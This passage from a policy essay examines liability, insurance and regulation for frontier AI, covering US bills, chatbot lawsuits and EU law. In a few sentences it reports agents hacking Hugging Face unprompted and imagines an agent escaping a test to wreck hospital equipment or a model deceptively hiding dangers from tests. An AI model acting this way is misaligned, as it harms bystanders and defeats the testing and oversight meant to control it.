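In Weil's scheme, a developer couldn't deploy a model unless it bought insurance or raised enough money to cover itself. An insurer's refusal would work much like a regulator's, except that the developer could try another insurer and might have no right to reasons or an appeal. Compulsory insurance also needs liability behind it, because a liability policy pays out only if the developer is liable. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working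 Group* (2025), point out that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

Insurers have some record of improving safety in computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard in the 2010s, but it also describes insurers moving away from AI coverage. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) is more sceptical about how much insurers can do. Cyber insurers can at least learn from a steady supply of claims, but no insurer has claims data on AI catastrophes.

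Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring against disasters this rare. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors that might expose them to ruinous lawsuits. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability at about $560 million per accident. Operators had to carry the private insurance then available, about $60 million, and the federal government covered the other $500 million. Today the operator of a large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that.

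The system easily covered the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, but it would not have covered the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation alone would reach 7.9 trillion yen, or about $70 billion.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers wouldn't have to cover several companies for one event. Liability would also be capped, because Trout thinks unlimited cover would be prohibitively expensive. He argues that a cap far above roughly $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work without making them more careful.

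Weil rejects the nuclear model because of its cap on liability. In his clinical trial example, a $200 billion cap would reduce the developer's expected liability from $2 billion to $400 million. He also argues that regulators can deal with the risk above the cap for reactors because they know how to make them safe, but that nobody can yet do this for advanced AI. But Trout's cap is already twenty times the largest policy Weil thinks insurers offer. Governments would probably have to provide much of the cover, and if they charged too little for it, they would remove the incentive to be careful.

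Trout accepts that insurers often do little to reduce risk. Inspections are expensive, an insurer's rivals benefit from any safety research it pays for, and customers who dislike its demands can leave. He expects these problems to shrink if the law makes insurance compulsory and the possible losses are so large that insurers have to pool their money. The insurers would then have no rivals, and developers couldn't go elsewhere. Without claims data, the insurers would also have to study how a disaster could happen and inspect developers closely.

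The nuclear industry meets both conditions. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers plants' liability to the public and sends engineers to inspect the plants. A separate insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once helped force out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by showing the company's board and the federal regulator its earlier warnings, which the utility had not acted on.

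That story is good evidence that private inspectors can have power, but a strong regulator supported those inspectors, and Trout doesn't claim that insurers could replace one. Inspectors also have decades to learn about a reactor, far longer than outside testers get with a new AI model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident, which would matter a great deal if strict liability and the cap applied only to certain events.

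Trout now has a commercial interest in the idea. He was consulting for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company when he and two of its founders argued in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance could do for AI what it did for fire safety in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia.

### Compensation or a price on risk

Each participant in Weil's clinical trial loses $100,000 and receives $20.1 million. This is hard to justify if tort law is a matter of corrective justice, the idea that someone who wrongs another person owes that person repair for the loss. The developer owes each participant $100,000 for what it did to them. The other $20 million reflects a danger to millions of strangers, and the participants receive it only because they are the ones who can sue.

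Weil treats liability as a price on risk, so how much the developer pays matters far more than who gets the money. He suggests putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. On this view, a developer that creates the same risk without injuring anyone should in principle pay just as much, but no one can sue it. A supporter of corrective justice would say that such a developer has nobody to compensate.

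A system designed to compensate victims can be poor at deterrence. The Price-Anderson Act gives people hurt in a nuclear accident a reliable source of money, but operators don't bear the cost of the worst accidents. Weil's system could instead fail to compensate some victims, because a $2 billion award to the first 100 claimants might leave too little for people the same model injures later.

Ramakrishnan thinks that justice between the parties is central to tort law, but that preventing harm may matter far more when the danger is a biological catastrophe. He is still reluctant to use injured people as a means of prevention. He would let someone hurt by an obviously malfunctioning model put her case to a jury without separate proof that the developer was careless, even though the public might learn more about the company if she had to search for that proof. She will probably settle, and the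 public may learn very little.

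## Frontier AI liability in legislatures and courts

Legislators have mostly not taken up Weil's proposal of punitive damages for near misses or Trout's proposal of an insurance pool. Their bills address simpler questions, mainly how careless a developer must be to be held liable and who can sue. California's SB 1047 was the first to come close to becoming law, reaching the governor's desk in 2024.

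### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime.

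Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

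Only the attorney general could have sued for breaches of these safety duties. The maximum penalty for a first violation that hurt someone would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, which is small compared with a $500 million disaster. But the attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order, and the bill did not change victims' existing tort claims. The safety protocol and audits would probably have been very useful to victims' lawyers.

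The bill's supporters disagreed about whether the state should act before anyone was hurt. Anthropic, though founded by people worried about catastrophe, asked legislators in July 2024 to drop most enforcement before harm and rely on the threat of liability afterward. Wiener's August amendments partly met this request by limiting the main penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. He did not call for government power to block releases until 2026.

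SB 1047 brought the two approaches together better than most later bills. Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, sponsored it with Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a letter of support with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it.

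OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should make such rules. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that developers would be held responsible for misuse they couldn't control, which would discourage them from releasing open models. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. AlgorithmWatch's complaint was similar, but Lofgren's helped the companies that AlgorithmWatch was criticising.

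Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

Newsom's point about smaller models is a fair criticism of any threshold based on cost. His point about settings makes sense for software that screens benefit claims, but much less for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because the person who misuses the model chooses the setting. California passed a narrower law on frontier models, SB 53, a year later.

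### Rival bills in Illinois

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on AI liability in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by entering a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

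The liability shield would start at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). This gives developers a strange incentive, because crossing the threshold would remove their liability. For example, a careless developer whose model enables a cyberattack could owe $900 million if the attack destroys that much property, but would owe nothing if it destroys $1.1 billion.

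The shield would also reward developers for not looking for dangers, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that never tested for a danger would be hard to call reckless, although a court might well call it negligent. The safety protocol is supposed to make up for this, but Munis reports that the bill had no way to enforce it. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in the article, says that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind.

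Limiting liability has some justification when harms are so large that no developer could pay for them, but OpenAI could pay $1 billion. The Price-Anderson Act capped liability but also provided money for victims, while SB 3444 provides them only with published documents. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI told Wired that the bill reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

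Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261. That bill would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Using reporting for catastrophic risks and liability for harm to children is sensible, because an injured child has parents who can sue, while a narrowly avoided catastrophe may have no claimant. But the bill's liability rule wouldn't cover an attack that killed 1,000 adults, so their families would depend on ordinary tort law.

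In late March, SB 3444 was with the Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media, which had until April 24 to act. Experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis had already proposed a narrower exchange of immunity for disclosure. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, her bill would protect developers only when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, and only if the developers published a model's key design specifications. A doctor can read those specifications before deciding whether to rely on the model, but victims of a cyberattack don't have that choice.

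### Hacking by AI agents

By the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration was also promoting liability, but as a substitute for new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On October 9 a White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify what would happen if they failed to.

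Existing law may not do what Bessent wants. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. Stanciuc also quotes Weil, who worries that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for without anyone being legally responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more hopeful about civil claims. He told a Senate hearing on September 30 that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both apply (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

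Ohm testified alongside three people from AI safety organisations. As one would expect, his recommendations mostly concerned liability, while theirs mostly concerned transparency. Ohm suggested letting victims of agents' cyberattacks sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also wanted strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access throughout development. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how they divide their computing power. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR called for more public disclosure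 about models' abilities and incidents.

This is only a handful of people, and senators may have invited each to speak about his speciality. The proposals also complement each other, since a victim trying to prove what an agent did would need the logs that Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose.

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day with the Democrat Chris Murphy. Hawley isn't sure that AI will threaten humanity's survival, but his support for the bill doesn't depend on that. If an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

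*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, sets out the bill's main provisions. The bill would amend the federal hacking law to create civil and criminal liability for operators and developers of AI agents. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

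A "should have known" standard would remove some of the advantage of not testing, an advantage that SB 3444 would increase. The standard is harder to defend in a criminal case, because American criminal law usually reserves prison for people who meant to do wrong or knew they were taking a serious risk. A lawyer who cares about due process should worry about jailing an engineer for carelessness, but civil liability doesn't raise that problem.

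On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, carried by Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

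Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and wrecks a hospital's equipment. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the developer's liability would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Under the CLAIM Act, the hospital would not have to show that the safeguards were unreasonable, but it would still have to show that the agent caused the damage. The table compares the bills' rules for developers.

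| Bill | Harm covered | When the developer would be liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | It failed to take reasonable care or broke another of the bill's duties |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | It acted intentionally or recklessly, or did not meet the publication rules |
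| Illinois SB 3261 | A child's death, injury or severe distress | Its model caused the harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by AI agents | It lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act | Harm to third parties from AI agents | Its agent caused the harm, even if it took reasonable care |

Neither federal bill makes liability depend on the amount of harm, so both would let courts deal with small incidents before a large one happens. Weil's theory relies on such early cases, but without the punitive damages he proposes, a developer would pay only for the harm that happened.

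Safety and consumer groups have united more firmly behind rules that apply before harm occurs. On September 16, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), doesn't mention liability. But the groups also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, and most injury claims arise under state law.

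The Great American AI Act, a draft federal framework that Trahan worked on with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would protect those claims by preserving common-law remedies, including product liability, and general laws such as those on civil rights, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Democrats plan bills on independent testing, consumer protection and liability once they take control of Congress in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

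### What the chatbot cases decided

Courts have had to consider AI developers' liability before Congress has legislated on it. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a character on the company's app, Character.AI. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

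In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. Product liability law normally covers physical goods, and courts have often refused to apply it to ideas. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about what the characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. She let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had helped build its models into the app, which matters for any company that supplies a model to another.

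The judge did not decide what caused Sewell's death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss must assume the claimant's allegations are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the question.

Causation is also central to *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

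California's design-defect law could help the Raines. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state's supreme court, if a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Supporters of licensing want to place a similar but larger burden of proof on frontier developers before anyone is hurt.

Both Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew, testified to senators in September 2025. Later that month, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The law firm Leake Andersson's post *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the act would allow claims for defective design, failure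 to warn and breach of express warranty. The bill was written with grieving parents in mind, but it could therefore also govern claims after a catastrophe.

### From one death to thousands

Parts of the chatbot rulings would apply fairly easily to a catastrophe. If an app is a product, victims don't have to be users to sue. California's supreme court decided in 1969 that bystanders hurt by a defective car can sue its manufacturer, and someone whose ventilator stops during an AI-assisted attack is a bystander in much the same sense.

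Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses is harder to apply to a model that explains how to grow a virus. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard a case brought by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court ruled that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A model that corrects someone's laboratory technique step by step seems closer to a chart, but a court could reasonably disagree. An agent that breaks into a power company's computers is an easier case, because the claim concerns what the software did.

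Causation would probably be harder to prove after a catastrophe. Sewell and Adam each used a known service, and the companies had records of the conversations, whereas a terrorist might have used an open model that left no records. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a defendant responsible for another person's suicide or a third party's crime. If the Raines won because OpenAI's systems had repeatedly flagged a danger and the company hadn't acted, victims of an attack could make the same argument about flagged requests for help with pathogens. But a victory based on a child's dependence on a chatbot would do little to help them.

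### Europe keeps one directive and drops another

The AI Liability Directive, one of two liability laws the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people sue over someone's fault in building or using an AI system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The directive would have covered whatever harm national law recognised, including discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

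The new Product Liability Directive survived, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's own servers. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* treats both directives as acknowledging that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in gathering and presenting evidence.

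The new directive addresses that disadvantage by letting a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The new directive also makes changes that matter for catastrophic harm, including removing caps on liability. The 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. Germany's cap was €85 million, which would have allowed an average of only €85,000 per death if a defect had killed 1,000 people there. Under the new directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. An attacker's crime would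 therefore be a weaker defence than in the United States, although victims would still have to show that the model was defective and not just useful to a criminal.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover equipment used only for work, so a hospital could not use it to claim for a wrecked scanner, though an injured patient could claim. It also does not cover discrimination or a wrongly refused loan. So the EU kept the proposal more useful to victims of an AI-assisted attack and dropped the one that would have helped people in OQ's position more.

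Manufacturers also keep a defence that could matter a great deal for frontier AI. Unless a country removes it, a company is not liable for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer could not use this defence for a danger that standard tests would have revealed. It might succeed if deceptive behaviour by the model had hidden the danger from every test then available, and the victims would then have to look for a claim under national law.

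## Product safety and fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The EU's new liability directive lets people claim compensation after a defective product has harmed them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to keep harmful AI systems off the market. It uses a method that the EU developed for toys, lifts and medical devices, and lawyers have argued since the first draft about whether that method can protect fundamental rights.

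### How a product gets its CE mark

The method dates from the mid-1980s. Ho-Dac (2023) explains in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that the EU had until then tried to harmonise national product laws in too much detail. Legislators now write only "essential requirements", such as a rule that toys must not endanger children. The European Commission then asks private standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into technical specifications called harmonised standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, mention separate toy standards for trampolines, chemistry sets and "olfactory board games".

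A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can try to meet the requirements another way, but that usually costs more and carries more legal risk.

Before selling the product, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the requirements. For many products it does this alone. For some riskier ones it needs a "notified body", typically a private certification firm that it chooses. It then adds the CE mark and can sell the product anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order a recall, but unlike a medicine, the product does not need a public authority's approval before it is sold. The EU justifies this by arguing that the manufacturer knows the product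 best.

This works reasonably well for toys because people mostly agree on what makes a toy dangerous, and a laboratory can measure how much lead is in the paint.

### A recruitment tool on its way to market

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires some systems to disclose that they are AI. Its longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses in eight areas, including policing, education, public benefits and employment.

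Suppose a German company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain and a city council both want it. The duties below were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

The company first has to work out whether its tool is high-risk. The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It exempts tools that do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as putting CVs into one format, but this tool doesn't qualify because it profiles people.

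The company next has to carry out risk management, which means identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, then reducing them and testing the result. The Act allows some risk to remain if it is "acceptable", and in practice the company decides what is acceptable.

If the tool learned from the records of past hires, most of whom were men, it may rank women lower. The company therefore has to check its training data for bias and make sure the data represent the people the tool will assess. To do this, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health. Data-protection law normally restricts the use of such information, but the Act makes an exception with strict conditions. The company also has to design the tool to keep logs and let a person override it, and write instructions that state its accuracy and limits. It must document all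 of this in a technical file that authorities can demand but the public can't see.

The company assesses its own tool, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to check the file. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, and the provider can avoid this by following harmonised standards in full.

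The supermarket and the council are "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use a system in their work. They have to follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, tell applicants about the tool, and have someone with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee it. The council, unlike the supermarket, also has to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, because it is a public body.

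### What the 2021 draft left out

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 to protect people's safety and rights and to stop member states from passing conflicting laws. Ho-Dac notes that no earlier product-safety law of this type had listed fundamental rights among the interests it protected.

The draft Act gave almost no role to the people whose rights were at stake, an omission that Europe's data-protection authorities called a "blind spot". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that people harmed by an AI system had no right to complain to a market surveillance authority as they could to a data-protection authority. They couldn't sue under the Act either, and only those with duties under it could challenge a regulator's decision. If a regulator did nothing, nobody outside could force it to act. Inaction seemed likely because the Commission expected each country to need only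 1 to 25 extra full-time staff.

In November 2021, more than 100 civil-society groups demanded rights for affected people and a duty on deployers to assess the effects of high-risk systems. The European Parliament adopted much of this in June 2023, but its negotiations with the member states led to a weaker version that December.

| Provision | Parliament's position in 2023 | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
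| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Almost all deployers of high-risk systems would do one, and could not use the system without a plan to reduce the harms they found | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance do one and notify the authority |
| Complaint (Article 85) | A person could complain, and take the authority to court if it ignored her | Anyone can complain, and the authority has to take the complaint into account |
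| Explanation (Article 86) | The deployer would explain the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives this right |

Article 27 requires the council to describe who the tool will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the council will do if harm occurs. Writing this description could lead a conscientious official to notice that the tool marks down parents who took time off work. But the council can write all this down and use the tool anyway. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts the Act with environmental law, which can force a decision "in public before the system is put to use".

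Article 86 is probably the most useful of the three to a rejected applicant. An employer that has to explain the main elements of its decision may have to admit that a gap in her CV counted against her, which is more than Mariam learned from Jordan's National Aid Fund. The applicant's next step is less clear. An authority can consider her complaint and do nothing, and *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't guarantee compensation. She would have to sue under discrimination or data-protection law.

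### How frontier models got into a product law

Product law normally sets rules according to a product's intended use, so the 2021 draft had none for general-purpose models. The member states were already discussing general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the position they adopted a week later mostly left the Commission to adapt the high-risk rules to it. Parliament wrote separate duties for "foundation models" in 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules late that year, partly to protect European developers, and the December compromise put most of the burden on providers of the largest models.

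Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with exceptions for open models. Article 51 creates a second category for models with "systemic risk", which is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through products built on the models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Article 52 requires the provider of such a model to notify the Commission and lets the provider argue that the model is an exception. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

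Article 55 contains the main safety duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

These duties are too brief for an engineer to follow, and there was no harmonised standard to fill in the details. The Commission therefore had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to:

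- write a framework that explains how they will manage systemic risk;
- identify the risks of each model, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- analyse each risk with tests, threat scenarios and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be;
- compare the result with criteria they have set in advance, and hold the model back or restrict it if the risk is too high;
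- send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on the model when they release it.

Safety researchers would recognise most of this, because it follows the companies' own frameworks quite closely. The provisions on fundamental rights are weaker than in early drafts, which required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The final version requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but a company can conclude that discrimination isn't one of them.

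Signing a code of practice doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act. According to the recitals to the EU's Omnibus, these codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, although a company can rely on an adequate code to show that it meets its duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the general-purpose AI code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

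### Can a standard certify respect for a right?

The Austrian law professor Christiane Wendehorst distinguishes two kinds of AI risk. Safety risks are risks of death, injury and damage to property. Fundamental-rights risks include discrimination, manipulation and surveillance. A broken leg is a harm regardless of who caused it or why, but rejecting an application violates someone's rights only if the reason was unlawful. An inspector must therefore make a legal judgement to identify a rights violation, but not to identify a physical harm.

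The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* similarly argues that product rules set out in advance what a manufacturer must do, usually with numbers, while courts work out the content of a right afterwards, in individual disputes.

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if nobody accounts for the structural differences between them. They base this argument on three familiar problems in technology law: technology changes faster than rules, the legal category lawmakers choose for a technology shapes how they see it, and institutions keep working as they were designed to. In an earlier draft, they described the second problem more bluntly as a mismatch between means and ends. The third seems especially serious here because an authority that has spent decades inspecting lifts may not understand indirect discrimination.

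The recruitment tool shows how the mismatch arises. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the employer requires five years of unbroken experience. Five hundred of the men meet this requirement but only 300 of the women do, because more women have taken time off to raise children. A tool that applies the requirement perfectly shortlists 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Shortlisting 400 of each would equalise the rates, but the tool would then leave out 100 men who meet the requirement and include 100 women who don't.

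Under a standard, the tool could count as fair because it makes no errors, or as unfair because the rates differ. Under EU discrimination law, its legality depends on whether the rule puts women at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Unbroken experience might be necessary for a surgeon, but it is hard to see why a supermarket would need it for someone who stacks shelves. The same tool with the same rates could therefore be lawful for one job and unlawful for another, and the developer may not know which jobs its customers will use it for.

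A standard can require the developer of a recruitment tool to measure how often it shortlists men and women, report how reliable those figures are and warn customers about any gap. It can't certify that the tool respects the right to equal treatment, but these requirements would still be valuable because many employers have never checked for such a gap.

Someone also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. If a standard sets the limit, committees at CEN and CENELEC make that decision. Companies can afford to send experts to these committees, but consumer groups often can't, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standard. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that the "real rule-making" would happen there, and that handing such questions to private bodies could expose the whole system of product standards to constitutional challenge. If no standard sets a limit, each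 developer sets its own. In both cases a political choice ends up looking like a technical one, which is Kaminski's complaint about the safety factor for carcinogens.

The Code of Practice has the same weakness for catastrophic risk, because each company proposes its own criteria for how much risk of a pandemic is acceptable. People who distrust a software firm's judgement about discrimination have at least as much reason to distrust an AI developer's judgement about pandemic risk.

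A self-assessment proves that the company has compiled a file and that someone has signed a declaration. This has some value because a false declaration can lead to a fine and the file can become evidence. But like a tax return, a self-assessment is informative mainly if the person filing it thinks somebody might audit it. *The European Union's AI Act* argues that the law gives providers crucial regulatory tasks without adequate oversight. A CE mark might even make things worse if a hiring manager takes it as proof that the tool is fair.

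There is still a good case for combining product safety with fundamental rights. A woman rejected by the tool sees only her own result and can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. The developer can compare thousands of results, so requiring it to check for bias before release can reveal discrimination that no individual applicant could detect.

The technical file can also help someone enforce a right. Under Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about a high-risk system when they need them, which may give the applicant better evidence. She also keeps the rights she had before, because a CE mark doesn't protect the supermarket from a discrimination claim. Ho-Dac, who volunteers on France's AI standards committee, says standards could make engineers think about rights and are meant to support the law, not replace it.

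*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) defends the AI Act as a way to regulate early and adapt later, and compares it with the regulation of aircraft and medicines. The comparison is a little awkward, because the Act mostly does not require the official approval that aircraft and medicines need.

Almada and Petit's warning seems right about certification, but too pessimistic if taken as a verdict on the whole Act. A conformity assessment is a poor way to decide whether a system violates rights. It could still be a decent way to collect the evidence that courts and equality bodies need, though there has been no opportunity to test this yet.

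### The law in December 2026

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once the necessary standards or guidance were available, with final deadlines in case they weren't. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The EU justified the delay by saying the standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time.

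| Rules | Original start | Start now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Rights to complain and to an explanation | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and the fundamental-rights impact assessment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
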